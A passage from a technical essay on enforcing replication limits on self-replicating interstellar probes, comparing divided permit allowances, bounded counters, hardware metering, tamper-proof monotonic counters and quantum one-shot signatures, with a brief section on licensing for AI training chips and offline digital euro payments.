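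Kent names three drawbacks. The bank learns in advance where the customer will be able to spend, which compromises her privacy, although an issuer of probe licences would probably welcome the information. She also has to commit to a place before she knows where she will need the token. Finally, the token must follow one definite path, so its route can depend only on news that reaches that path, not on everything her scattered agents learn. These limits on flexibility are more serious for probes, as a later section explains.

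For probes, the weak point is the agent. In Kent's scheme, the bank completely trusts its agents, who are separate from the customer, but a probe's verifier is inside the machine whose reproduction it is supposed to limit. If the verifier at P confirms both Q and Z, the chain splits in two and both branches look valid.

### Dividing an allowance

To name a single user in every licence, the issuer must know every user's key. It knows the keys in the first probes, but the verifiers of later generations create theirs light years away, and reporting each new key home would bring back the long round trips. The issuer can avoid this by giving the first probe an allowance, a number of births it may authorize, and letting it divide the allowance among its daughters.

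Databases have used a similar technique for decades. In the escrow method, which Patrick O'Neil described in 1986, a system sets aside part of a limited quantity for one transaction so that others can't use it up. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) adapts this idea for copies of a database in different parts of the world, with no central authority to manage the shares.

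They call their design a bounded counter. Suppose a counter stands at 40 and must never fall below 10. There are then 30 "rights" to subtract one, and three sites might receive 10 each. A site that subtracts 5 uses up 5 of its own rights, and it needs no permission because the three sites together can't subtract more than 30. If a site runs out, it must either refuse to subtract more or obtain rights from another site.

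To find how many rights it has left, a site calculates

rights created locally + rights received − rights transferred − rights used.

For example, a site that starts with 30 rights, transfers 10 to each of two other sites and uses 5 has 5 left. Only the site can transfer or use its rights, so its records include every reduction. They may not yet include rights that another site has sent, in which case they show fewer rights than the site has. An account with one owner is safe for the same reason, and the rule holds even if the sites stop communicating.

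Balegas and colleagues tested the design in data centres on the east and west coasts of the United States and in Europe. They started a counter at 6,000 and had clients at all three sites subtract from it. The bounded counter never went past its limit, while an ordinary replicated counter did, and the excess grew with the number of clients. Sites handled most requests quickly using rights they already held, with occasional delays when one had to ask another for more.

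Zhu and Wang's work suggests that some division of this kind is unavoidable. They consider two groups of agents that have lost contact, each with a record showing one unit left to spend. Both groups spend it. When contact returns, the system may adopt the latest record, which shows a balance of zero and looks correct even though the agents have spent two units. Zhu and Wang prove that a unit cannot safely remain available to both groups, so the units must be divided between them beforehand if each is to keep spending while out of contact.

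Probes at different stars are out of contact for years at a time, so an issuer that wants them to reproduce without waiting has to divide its permission among them before they separate.

### Twelve permits

The rule for dividing an allowance is simple. A parent with a permits builds n daughters, gives the daughters a₁, a₂, … , aₙ permits and keeps b for itself. The numbers must satisfy

n + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ + b = a.

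Each birth costs one permit, and every permit that remains belongs to exactly one probe.

Suppose the issuer gives the first probe 12 permits. The probe uses 2 to build two daughters and gives each daughter 5, which leaves it with none. Each daughter then uses 2 permits to build two daughters of its own, and gives 2 permits to one and 1 to the other.

| Stage | Births so far | Unspent permits | Total |
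|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| First probe builds two daughters | 2 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 12 |
| Each daughter builds two more | 6 | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 12 |
| The third generation and its daughters use the rest | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The number of births plus unspent permits is always 12. Dividing the permits differently would change the shape of the family tree but not this total, so there can never be more than 13 probes, including the first. If a probe dies before using its permits, they are lost, and fewer than 13 probes are built.

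A daughter's verifier can check its own share without contacting another star. When it sends its fresh challenge, it includes a new public key. The parent then signs a division such as "from 12 permits, 5 to the daughter with nonce N₁ and 5 to the daughter with nonce N₂", and lists both daughters' keys. The daughter's verifier checks four things:

- the issuer's signature on the original 12 permits, and the parent's key in that grant
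- the parent's signature on the division
- its own nonce and key in the division
- that 2 births plus 5 and 5 permits make 12.

The daughter later divides its 5 permits in the same way. A granddaughter's verifier receives both divisions and follows them back to the issuer's grant. After 24 generations, a verifier would check 24 divisions, which any computer able to run a starship could do easily. If a parent builds its daughters at different times, it numbers its divisions and states how many permits remain after each. The later daughters then need copies of the earlier divisions to check where the balance came from.

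The issuer still has to choose the total number of licences before launch. It can send more later, but it must name one probe as the owner of each new licence.

### Ellery's counter

A limit that passes from parent to daughter does not automatically limit the population. Ellery proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides. In his design, a tail of blank memory cells leads into the memory that holds the probe's building instructions. Before replicating, the parent physically removes one memory cell from the tail, and each daughter receives a tail of the same reduced length. Replication stops when the tail runs out.

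The counter limits the number of generations. It is copied to every daughter, whereas an allowance is divided among them, so the totals differ enormously. The table compares the two for starting numbers of 12, 13 and 24, using Ellery's formula P = (1 + r)^i with his usual two daughters per parent in each generation.

| Starting number | Probes if parents divide it | Probes if parents copy it |
|---|---|---|
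| 12 | 13 | 531,441 |
| 13 | 14 | 1,594,323 |
| 24 | 25 | 282,429,536,481 |

Ellery gives 1.5 million probes for 13 generations, close to the 1.6 million in the table. For 24 generations he gives 424 billion, but his stated formula yields 282 billion. He gets the higher figure by adding up generations 0 to 24, which counts surviving probes repeatedly, as in his companion paper.

Ellery intends a large population, since he wants the probes to explore the Galaxy. But the total also depends on r, the number of daughters per generation, which the tail doesn't control. His design needs a second counter to stop each parent after two daughters, and a failure of this counter could set off uncontrolled replication. He compares that failure to cancer, where cells reactivate the enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres. Even if the tail worked, three daughters per generation would give 67 million probes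 after 13 generations, 42 times the intended number.

As a further safeguard, Ellery suggests a computer virus that activates if a parent begins a third daughter and disables the neural networks that control it. This might work, but it adds another mechanism that must not fail.

An allowance needs no second counter. An issuer that wanted Ellery's 1,594,323 probes could give the first one 1,594,322 permits. After it had built two daughters, the three probes could divide the remaining permits equally, taking 531,440 each. If one of them then built three daughters instead of the planned two in one generation, its branch would use up its permits sooner, but the total number of probes would be the same.

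However, the tail protects against restored backups in a way that permits in ordinary memory do not. Restoring an old backup would bring back a stored number or permit, but not a missing piece of hardware. Ellery prefers removing a real cell to changing a stored number because he considers it more robust.

### Two conflicting divisions

The rule for dividing permits works only if each parent divides a given allowance once. Suppose the first probe has 12 permits and signs a division that gives 5 each to daughters 1 and 2, with the other 2 spent on their births. It then signs another division of the same 12 permits, giving 5 each to daughters 3 and 4. Both divisions add up to 12, and each contains the right nonces, keys and signatures, so all four daughters start. The 4 births and 20 unspent permits now total 24, up from the original 12.

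The daughters' verifiers are working correctly, but daughters 1 and 2 have seen only one division, and daughters 3 and 4 have seen only the other. Anyone who saw both would know that the parent had cheated, but the pairs may have left for different stars. Numbering the divisions does not help, since the parent can give both the same number. A fresh challenge does not help either, because it proves that the parent signed a new approval for this daughter but does not show what else the parent has signed.

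The daughters may do the same. If every probe in the 12-permit tree signed two conflicting divisions of its share, the tree would produce at least 68 births instead of 12. A parent could also sign more than two. With a single permit, it could sign a thousand divisions and spend that permit on a different daughter in each.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. A parent that restarted from an old backup would again find 12 unspent permits in its log and divide them a second time. Engineers call such a return to an earlier state a rollback.

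The database research does not cover this case. Balegas and colleagues allow a site to crash, but assume that it recovers with its stored records intact. Zhu and Wang allow for malicious agents, but the agents can't alter the trusted store that records each budget. Payment systems have to deal with dishonest owners. *Stingray* (2025) applies bounded counters to payments from an account without using consensus, but it still requires certification of each transaction. Between stars, certification by other parties would bring back the delays that the divided allowance was meant to avoid.

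Hardware could stop a parent from signing a second division if it held the parent's key, kept its own count, and could not be copied or reset. If the key and the log are in ordinary memory, the limit of 12 depends on the parent's reliability.

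## The case for hardware that cannot be copied

A parent probe that stores its permits in memory can sign two conflicting divisions of them, because signing the first does not change the stored number. But if it has one spare computer chip and builds it into a daughter, it has no chip left for a second. An issuer could therefore limit births by limiting the supply of a part that probes need and cannot make. It could also tie each licence to a device that keeps its own count and that nobody can duplicate or reset.

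### Parts supplied from home

Freitas and Merkle call the components that a replicator needs but cannot make "vitamin parts". In one of their examples, a gut bacterium lacks the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. It survives in the gut, where thymidine is available, but dies within 72 hours outside the gut. Freitas and Merkle argue that the safety comes from being able to separate a replicator from something vital, whether or not the replicator is biological.

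*To evolve or not to evolve* proposes two controls of this kind for replicators on the Moon. The machines would need salt to make magnets, glass and silicone plastics, and salt is so scarce on the Moon that they would have to import it. Earth could halt their reproduction by stopping the shipments. A depot at the lunar south pole would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material. Ellery and Eiben accept that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and that supply depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew. An interstellar probe might find both salt and metals wherever it landed, so controlling raw materials is a poor way to limit its reproduction.

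A manufactured part would be better. The lunar machines would build their computers from vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials that the Moon can provide. Such machines presumably could not make modern microchips. An issuer could put the verifier on a microchip and pack a fixed number of these chips into the first probe. Each daughter would need one chip to start and would carry a share of the rest for its own daughters. Twelve chips would allow at most 12 births, because a parent could not give the same chip to two daughters, as it could with a permit. The scheme needs no signatures, logs or messages.

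The chips need not weigh much. A bare silicon chip one millimetre square and 0.2 millimetres thick weighs about half a milligram. Enough chips for the 1,594,322 births in the earlier example would weigh about three quarters of a kilogram, and enough for the 100 billion replications in Wiley's estimate would weigh about 47 tonnes, roughly a tenth of the payload in Freitas's 1980 design. Packaging and radiation shielding would add to this, but weight alone does not rule out the idea.

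Chips are less flexible than licences because the issuer cannot send more of them by radio. The issuer could combine the two by launching plenty of chips and requiring a licence for each one. The number of chips would then limit the total number of births, and the issuer would use licences to control how many occur within that limit.

Freitas and Merkle also favour a "broadcast architecture", in which replicators carry no building plans and a central computer sends them each instruction as they need it. They call this inherently safe because the individual machines cannot function on their own. It would not limit replication by interstellar probes in the same way, because instructions are data, and a probe that recorded the broadcast for one daughter could play it back for the next. The limit would hold only if the probe could not store what it received, and a starship needs memory for many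 other purposes.

### Identities from manufacturing variation

Supplied chips limit replication only as long as the probes cannot make their own. Even if probes do make chips, each chip can have an identity that does not come from its blueprint.

No two chips are exactly alike, even when a factory makes them from one template. Small differences in dimensions and film thickness cause signals to travel faster in some chips than in others. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that takes a string of bits, called a challenge, and returns a response that depends on the variations in its particular chip. In one common design, the challenge sets the routes of two signals and the response records which signal arrives first.

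*Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) describes how a chip can be identified by its responses to challenges. The chip's owner tests it with a set of challenges and stores the responses in a database. Later, the owner sends one of those challenges and checks that the response matches. Each challenge should be used only once, since an eavesdropper could record the response and repeat it.

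A chip can also prove its identity to parties who do not have the database. It converts one of its responses into a private key and shares the matching public key, which becomes its identity. The chip can recalculate the private key each time it starts, so it does not need to store the key. Heat and ageing may change a few bits of the response, and the chip must correct those errors to get the same key. In a probe, the correction would have to keep working for decades or longer.

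This kind of identity suits a self-replicating machine because the parent's private key is not in the memory it copies into its daughter. The parent builds the daughter's chip from the same instructions as its own, but the new chip has its own variations and so a different key. The daughter therefore cannot use a licence that names the parent's public key.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) identifies the device but does not limit how often it acts. It gives the same response to the same challenge every time, so a parent that relied on a PUF alone could approve any number of daughters under its own name.

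### Chips that stay locked

Chip designers already have a problem much like the issuer's. Many of them pay an outside factory, called a foundry, to make their chips. Koushanfar explains in *Hardware Metering* that the foundry needs a complete description of the design, which leaves the designer vulnerable to overproduction. Once the foundry has made the template, it can produce extra chips at little cost and sell them. A parent probe likewise has full instructions for building a daughter and can build more than the issuer allowed.

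Active hardware metering, which Alkabani and Koushanfar introduced, keeps each chip locked until the designer provides a key for it. The method changes the chip's control circuit, which moves between internal states according to its inputs. If the original circuit has m states and the chip records its current state in k one-bit memory cells, those cells can represent 2^k states. The designer chooses k so that 2^k is much larger than m, then adds connections from the extra states to the normal starting state.

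1. The foundry makes the chip. When it is switched on, its manufacturing variations determine which state it enters. This is almost certainly an extra state, in which the chip does not work.
2. The foundry reads the state and sends it to the designer.
3. The designer, who knows how the states are connected, works out a series of inputs that will take the chip from there to its normal starting state. This series is the key.
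4. The foundry enters the key and the chip starts to work.

In a small example, Alkabani and Koushanfar expand a design from five states to 32. Real circuits would have many more states. With 1,000 original states and 64 memory cells, the chance that a chip would start unlocked is about one in 18 quadrillion.

A foundry guessing the key would have to try up to 2^(bI) possible series of inputs, where b is the number of bits in each input and I is the number of inputs in the series. The designer can also add "black hole" states from which no input leads out, so a wrong guess may disable the chip.

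A key works only on chips that start in the same state, so the foundry cannot use one key to unlock a whole batch. The designer therefore controls how many chips work, even though the foundry controls how many it makes.

*EPIC* (2008), by Jarrod Roy and colleagues, applies the same principle. Each chip needs an external key that only the holder of the design rights can generate. According to TechNewsWorld, the chip creates a random, permanent identity of at least 64 bits when first turned on, and the manufacturer then connects it to the rights holder by telephone or internet for activation.

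Random 64-bit identities are long enough for most products but too short for Wiley's 100 billion probes. About 270 pairs of probes would share an identity by chance, and a key for one probe in a pair would also work for the other. With 128 bits, even a single match would be extremely unlikely.

The designers of these schemes aimed to make forgery more expensive than a licence, and did not claim that copying was impossible. Igor Markov, who worked on *EPIC*, told Machine Design that someone with a hundred million dollars could take a chip apart and reverse-engineer it (*Unique Locks on Microchips Could Reduce Hardware Piracy*). The expense is enough to deter a company that copies chips for profit, but a probe with faulty software would not compare costs this way.

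### Registering a new daughter

Hardware metering works on Earth because the designer can be contacted quickly. Roy told TechNewsWorld that nothing is known about a chip's identity before activation. The designer cannot prepare the key in advance, so every new chip has to be registered, a step called enrolment.

A newly built daughter has the same problem. Its identity does not exist until the parent makes its chip, and by then the issuer may be many light years away. The parent could send the identity home and wait for a key that would be safe from reuse, but the wait would be as long as with the issuer's register.

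Supplied chips avoid this delay. The issuer can record their identities before launch and sign a certificate for each chip's public key. Any verifier with the issuer's public key, at any distance from home, can then check that a chip is genuine.

If the probes make their own chips, the issuer has to delegate enrolment. It could certify the key of the first probe's secure chip, and each chip could then certify the keys of the chips in its probe's daughters. A verifier would follow the certificates back to the issuer, just as it follows the divisions of an allowance.

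A public key is only a number, so the parent's secure chip cannot determine from it whether the matching private key is inside a sealed chip or in ordinary memory, where the parent could copy it. The delegate would have to inspect the new chip or trust the equipment that made it. We assume in this section that each new secure chip is as sound as the verifier.

The delegate must also keep count, since it could certify a thousand daughters as easily as one.

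### Counters that cannot go back

*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) uses a digital wallet to explain why a trusted count is needed. A shop reduces the balance in the wallet and signs the new amount. A customer who keeps a signed copy of an old, larger balance can show it to another shop, which cannot tell offline that it is out of date. Sarmenta and colleagues conclude that offline payments cannot prevent this without some trusted component in the customer's device. Restoring an old allowance from a backup, deliberately or by accident, reuses an outdated balance in the same way.

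Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, designed a trusted log to sit inside a machine that nobody else has to trust. The machine can add entries to the log but has no command for replacing them. Each new entry x receives the next number, H, and a digest

d_H = h(H ‖ x ‖ d_(H−1))

where h is a hash function and ‖ joins the pieces of data together. Each digest depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every later digest. When another party asks about an entry, it includes a nonce, and the log signs its answer together with that nonce. The machine therefore cannot tell one party that entry 5 approves daughter 1 and tell another that entry 5 approves daughter 2.

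A complete log needs more trusted memory as it grows. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the trusted device to little more than a key and a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The rest of the machine can store the signed messages in ordinary memory.

Suppose the counter stands at c. The machine asks the device to sign a message and move the counter to c′. The device then does the following:

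1. It refuses if c′ is lower than c.
2. It signs the old value c, the new value c′ and a hash of the message, along with the identities of the device and the counter.
3. It sets the counter to c′ and releases the signature.

Once the device has signed a message that moves the counter from 4 to 5, it can never sign another message for that step. Anyone who receives the message knows this without asking what other recipients have seen. The trusted counter therefore replaces the witnesses in *AT2* and removes the years-long wait for their acknowledgements.

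Levin and colleagues also show that a device that has to sign n messages needs at least log₂ n bits of memory. With less, it would have fewer than n states, so it would sign two messages from the same state and have no record of the first when it signed the second. A PUF keeps no record, so it cannot limit reuse by itself. But a counter for 1,594,322 births needs only 21 bits, and one for 100 billion needs 37.

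If the power fails after the device has moved its counter but before the machine has saved the signature, the machine loses that use. If the device instead releases the signature before moving the counter, a well-timed power cut could allow two signatures for the same value. In TrInc, the device therefore stores the signature in a short queue before moving the counter. After a restart, it deletes any queued signature for a value beyond the current count. The machine can safely collect the remaining signatures again because they are the same as before.

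According to Levin and colleagues, the guarantee could fail only if the counter went down, someone broke the cryptography, two counters in one device had the same identity, or two devices had the same identity. TrInc's design prevents the counter from going down and gives each new counter a different number. It relies on standard methods for the cryptography and on the manufacturer, which for most probes is the parent, to give each device a unique identity.

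### A licence protocol with a counter

These components are enough for a complete protocol. Its nearest precedent is a digital cash scheme described by Sarmenta and colleagues, in which a customer's device contains a key that can sign only a limited number of times. The shop sends a random nonce, the device signs it, and the shop later exchanges the signature for money. In the probe version, the parent's secure chip replaces the customer's device, and the daughter's verifier replaces the shop.

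Let pk_P now be the public key of the parent's secure chip and sk_P the matching private key. The issuer signs a licence

m = (4711, n, pk_P, i)

where 4711 is the licence number, n is the number of births it allows and i is the number of a counter in the parent's secure chip. The licence must name the counter. Otherwise, the parent could create a new counter, which would start at zero, and use the licence all over again. The issuer must also use a different counter for each licence.

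1. The daughter's verifier generates a fresh challenge N and sends it to the parent.
2. The parent passes N to its secure chip and asks for the next use of licence 4711.
3. The secure chip advances counter i from c to c′ and signs

   τ = Sign(sk_P, (4711, i, c, c′, N)).

4. The parent sends the daughter the licence m, the issuer's signature σ, the two counter values and τ.
5. The daughter's verifier checks both signatures and its own challenge. It also checks that the licence names the same key and counter that the parent used, and that

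   0 ≤ c < c′ ≤ n.

The new value c′ is the use number, and the condition c′ ≤ n keeps it within the limit. The condition c < c′ is also needed because TrInc lets a device sign a nonce without advancing its counter, so that others can learn the current value. A verifier that checked only the use number would accept such a reading as a permission, and the parent could obtain unlimited readings.

The table shows what happens with a licence for three births.

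| What the parent presents | Counter | Challenge signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 0 to 1 | N₁ | Daughter starts |
| Second use | 1 to 2 | N₂ | Daughter starts |
| Copy of the second approval, at another star | 1 to 2 | N₂ | Refused, because the challenge is not the new daughter's own |
| Third use | 2 to 3 | N₃ | Daughter starts |
| Fourth use | 3 to 4 | N₄ | Refused, because the limit is 3 |
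| Reading of the counter | 3 to 3 | N₅ | Refused, because the counter has not advanced |

The protocol cannot permit more than n births as long as the secure chip works as designed. Every accepted approval uses up at least one whole number between 1 and n, and no two approvals can use the same number. Each approval contains one challenge, belonging to one daughter. If the parent skips from 0 to 3, it loses two births.

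Like a licence tied to the parent's own log, this method needs no message from another star, and other parents cannot use a copy of the licence. The counter also protects against rollback, because the secure chip keeps the latest count even if the parent is restored from an old backup.

### Dividing permits with the counter

The same method can stop a parent from dividing one allowance twice. The parent's chip moves the counter by one for the birth and by one more for each permit that the daughter receives. The daughter's allowance is then

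c′ − c − 1.

In the earlier example, the first probe has 12 permits and gives 5 to each of two daughters. The counter moves from 0 to 6 for the first daughter, counting one permit used for the birth and the five given to the daughter, and from 6 to 12 for the second. Dividing the same 12 permits again would require the counter to go back to zero.

The approval must also include the public key of the daughter's secure chip and identify an unused counter on that chip. The counter limits the daughter to five permits, which the daughter can divide in the same way. Because the signed steps never overlap, all the births and unused permits add up to no more than 12. This prevents the conflicting divisions that make an allowance stored in ordinary memory unenforceable.

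The parent would need only one counter for each allowance, but an issuer that sent out many separate licences would need many counters. The security chips that Sarmenta and colleagues considered were required to hold only four counters, and a computer could use only one of them between restarts. The researchers proposed a modified chip that uses a tree of hashes to protect a large number of virtual counters. The counters' values can be stored in ordinary memory, and the work of checking or advancing one grows only with the logarithm of the number of counters.

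### AI chips and the digital euro

Engineers are working on similar controls for computer chips and money. In 2024 James Petrie proposed a system for chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, in which a chip stops working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. The chip would need to run only approved firmware, prevent a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie judged from public documents that Nvidia's H100 chip already had these features, so a firmware update might be enough to add licensing. He acknowledged that physical attacks could still defeat the system.

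In a 2025 design, Petrie proposed building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. The blocks check the regulator's signature and generate random nonces, so an old licence cannot work again. The design is a proposal, not a description of a chip on sale. Chips are easier to enrol than probes would be, because a factory can register each chip before selling it.

The European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro that people could also use offline. Secure hardware in a phone or payment card would hold the money, and two people close to each other could pay without an internet connection. No bank or central register would check the payment as it happened, so the payer's device would have to prevent double-spending. In October 2025 the bank said that a pilot could begin in mid-2027 and the first issue could follow in 2029 if the EU adopted the necessary law in 2026. On that timetable,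 the offline system has not yet been tested by public use as of 2026.

### Hardware that wears out

A counter could also be a part that physically wears out. In 2017 Zhaoxia Deng and colleagues proposed security hardware made from tiny mechanical switches that fail after a limited number of uses. In one example, a phone's owner unlocks it 50 times a day for five years, or 91,250 times. If every attempt had to pass through hardware that wore out after about that many uses, a thief would run out of attempts before guessing a good password.

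In a probe, each approval would wear down the part needed to make approvals, and restoring an old backup would not repair it. Removing memory cells in Ellery's generation counter has the same advantage.

Individual switches wear out after very different lengths of time, so Deng and colleagues combine many of them, with redundant coding, to narrow the range between the fewest and the most uses the hardware will allow. The limit remains statistical, so an issuer that needed an exact number of births would still need a digital counter. The switches could then provide a second, somewhat higher limit in case the counter failed.

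## The case for keys that can sign only once

In the counter protocol, the parent's secure chip holds a key that could sign any number of approvals, and only the counter beside it limits how many it signs. Anyone who broke open the chip and copied the key could sign without the counter. A key that stopped working after one signature would remove this weakness.

Computer scientists have had "one-time" signatures since the 1970s. The signer is supposed to use each key only once, but nothing prevents a second use. Since 2020 cryptographers have studied a quantum version, the one-shot signature, in which signing a message destroys the key.

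### Lamport's one-time signature

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a signature scheme that needs only a one-way function h, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. To sign a four-bit message, the signer first chooses eight random secrets, two for each bit position. Let x(i, b) be the secret for position i and bit b, where b is 0 or 1. The eight secrets are the private key, and the eight values h(x(i, b)) are the public key.

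To sign a message, the signer reveals one secret for each bit. For the message 0110, these are x(1, 0), x(2, 1), x(3, 1) and x(4, 0). The verifier applies h to each secret and compares the results with the public key. Nobody else can sign a different message, because that would require a secret the signer has not revealed.

Suppose the signer then uses the same key to sign 0011.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
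|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets revealed by signing 0110 | for 0 | for 1 | for 1 | for 0 |
| Secrets revealed by signing 0011 | for 0 | for 0 | for 1 | for 1 |
| Bits that anyone can now sign | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

Anyone who has seen both signatures knows both secrets for positions 2 and 4, so they can also sign 0010 and 0111, which the signer never signed. In general, anyone who has seen signatures on two messages that differ in d positions can sign 2^d messages, including the original two.

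Reuse weakens a key more slowly when the messages are longer. Signers usually sign a 256-bit hash of the message, and two such hashes differ in about 128 positions. After two signatures, a forger would still have to find a message whose hash matched both in the other 128 positions, which would take about 2^128 attempts. After five signatures, only about 16 positions would still have an unrevealed secret, and about 65,000 attempts would be enough.

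A one-time signature scheme relies on the signer to sign only once, because the private key is a list of numbers that the signer still has after signing. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Lamport's signer, who is unwilling to sign twice, with a signer who is unable to. Lamport's signer is unwilling because signing twice risks forgery, but a parent that wants extra daughters has little reason to fear that someone else will forge its signature. Some signature schemes go further and expose the key of anyone who signs twice, as the next section explains. Deleting the secrets after use would not help if an old backup still contained them.

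Even a key that could sign only once would not be enough by itself, because the signer could show one signature to any number of verifiers. The signed message therefore has to identify the daughters.

Making the secrets quantum does not solve the problem either. Goldin and Morimae (2026), in *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money*, describe a one-bit version of Lamport's scheme in which the two secrets are quantum states. The signer hands over one state to sign 0 and the other to sign 1. An outsider who receives one state cannot produce the other, but the signer can hand over both. The scheme therefore prevents forgery but does not protect verifiers from a signer who signs both 0 and 1, as a licence must.

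### The no-cloning theorem

A one-shot signature depends on a restriction on copying quantum states. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a superposition

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The qubit is then left in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩ to match the result, so the original values of a and b are lost.

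The no-cloning theorem, published in 1982, rules out a machine that can copy any unknown quantum state. In *Public-Key Quantum Fire and Key-Fire From Classical Oracles* (2025), Çakan, Goyal and Shmueli count it among the best-known principles of quantum mechanics.

The proof is short. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one that starts as |0⟩. It would have to make these two changes:

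|0⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine acts on each part of a superposition separately. If it receives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must produce

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

Two real copies of the original would instead be

½(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩).

Measuring both qubits always gives matching results in the first state but different results half the time in the second, so the states are different and the machine cannot exist. A machine that copies only |0⟩ and |1⟩ is still possible, which is why ordinary data can be copied.

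The theorem applies to unknown states, but a parent probe would make its own signing key and would know the procedure, so it might run the procedure twice. Amos and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a hash function H that gives the same output for many inputs.

1. The signer prepares a superposition of all possible inputs.
2. It calculates H for the whole superposition at once.
3. It measures the output and gets a random value y. The remaining state |ψ_y⟩ is a superposition of only those inputs whose hash is y.

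Running the procedure again gives a different y. If the signer made two copies of |ψ_y⟩, it could measure both and would probably get two different inputs with the same hash. Such a pair is called a collision. If nobody can feasibly find collisions in H, nobody can make two copies of |ψ_y⟩, not even the signer who made the first.

### What a one-shot signature guarantees

Amos and colleagues turned such states into signing keys. Their definition starts with a common reference string, crs, which someone generates once and makes public. Anyone with a quantum computer can then run

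KeyGen(crs) → (pk, |sk⟩) and Sign(crs, |sk⟩, m) → σ

and anyone with an ordinary computer can check the result with

Verify(crs, pk, m, σ).

Only the signing key |sk⟩ is a quantum state. The public key, the message and the signature are ordinary bits that a probe could store or send by radio.

A scheme is secure if any efficient quantum attacker has only a negligible chance of finding one public key pk, two different messages m₀ and m₁, and valid signatures σ₀ and σ₁ on them under pk. The attacker generates the key and chooses both messages, so the guarantee holds even when the signer is dishonest. It therefore prevents a signer from signing two different messages under one key, without the need for witnesses.

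A secure chip with a monotonic counter can enforce this rule, so *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in saying that a purely classical system could do so only through some form of global consensus, such as a blockchain or a trusted bulletin board. But the verifier must trust the signer's chip, whereas with a one-shot signature it doesn't need to trust anything the signer owns.

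One proposed use is money without a blockchain. In the scheme that Amos and colleagues describe, a coin consists of a chain of public keys and signatures, along with the quantum signing key for the last public key in the chain. To make a payment:

1. The receiver generates a new key pair and sends the public key to the payer.
2. The payer signs that public key, which destroys the payer's own signing key.
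3. The payer sends the signature and the chain to the receiver, who checks every link back to the first key.

To spend the coin twice, the payer would have to sign two different public keys with the same signing key. Nakamoto argued that a payee can rule out an earlier payment only by knowing about every transaction. With keys that can sign only once, the payee needs to see only one chain, because a valid link rules out any other payment from the same key.

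The receiver's key has to come first, because if the payer could pay with a single message, it could send copies of that message to several people.

A mint can start the chain by signing the first public key and the coin's value. Without a mint, the first key could count as a coin only if it began with a certain number of zeros, so that making one would require a lot of computing. Amos and colleagues concede that such a currency would inflate hugely as computers improved. Replication licences avoid this problem because the issuer takes the place of the mint.

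### The Shmueli-Zhandry construction

Amos and colleagues also proposed a one-shot signature scheme with a proof that it was secure. In 2023, another researcher reported a serious error in the proof, and Amos and colleagues withdrew it. Nobody found an attack on the scheme, but it was unclear whether secure one-shot signatures could exist until Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) gave a different construction with a new proof in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*.

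They start with a secret permutation Π, which rearranges all the strings of n bits. For an input x, let y be the first r bits of Π(x) and w the remaining n − r bits. The value y is the hash of x. Each y also has a secret matrix A_y and a secret vector b_y, both made of random bits. As w varies, the points

u = A_y w + b_y

form a set S_y, with addition modulo 2. Mathematicians call such a set a coset.

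Everyone can use three functions that depend on these secrets:

- P(x) returns y and u.
- P⁻¹(y, u) returns x if u is in S_y, and an error symbol if it is not.
- D(y, v) reports whether v is perpendicular to the directions in which S_y extends, meaning that vᵀA_y = 0.

The signer generates a key as follows.

1. It prepares a superposition of all 2^n inputs x.
2. It applies P, so that every x in the superposition is accompanied by its y and u.
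3. It uses P⁻¹ to erase x. If x remained, its link to u would spoil the later steps.
4. It measures y, which becomes the public key. The signing key is what remains, a superposition of all the points in S_y.

To see how signing works, suppose S_y contains 001, 010, 100 and 111. A valid signature on the bit 0 is any point in S_y that begins with 0, so either 001 or 010. The signer measures only the first bit of its key. If the result is 0, it measures the other two bits and publishes the point it finds. If the result is 1, it uses D to restore the superposition and tries again. Signing takes about two attempts on average. This simplified version of the signing procedure comes from a later paper, *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025).

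The verifier uses P⁻¹ to check that the point is in S_y, then checks that its first bit matches the message.

The signer can undo measuring one bit but not measuring the whole point. The probability of restoring the key equals the share of S_y that remains in the superposition. Measuring the first bit leaves half of S_y. Measuring the whole point leaves only that point, which is a quarter of S_y in the example. If S_y has 2^128 points, the chance of restoring the key after measuring the whole point is one in 2^128.

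A second signature would also reveal a collision. If the signer had two points in S_y, P⁻¹ would turn them into two different inputs with the same hash y. Guessing a point in S_y would work in the small example, where S_y contains half of all three-bit strings, but in a real scheme S_y would be a tiny fraction of the space.

### What the proof assumes

Shmueli and Zhandry prove security in two stages. In the first, they treat P, P⁻¹ and D as oracles, meaning functions that anyone can run but nobody can look inside. The proof in this setting needs no unproven assumptions.

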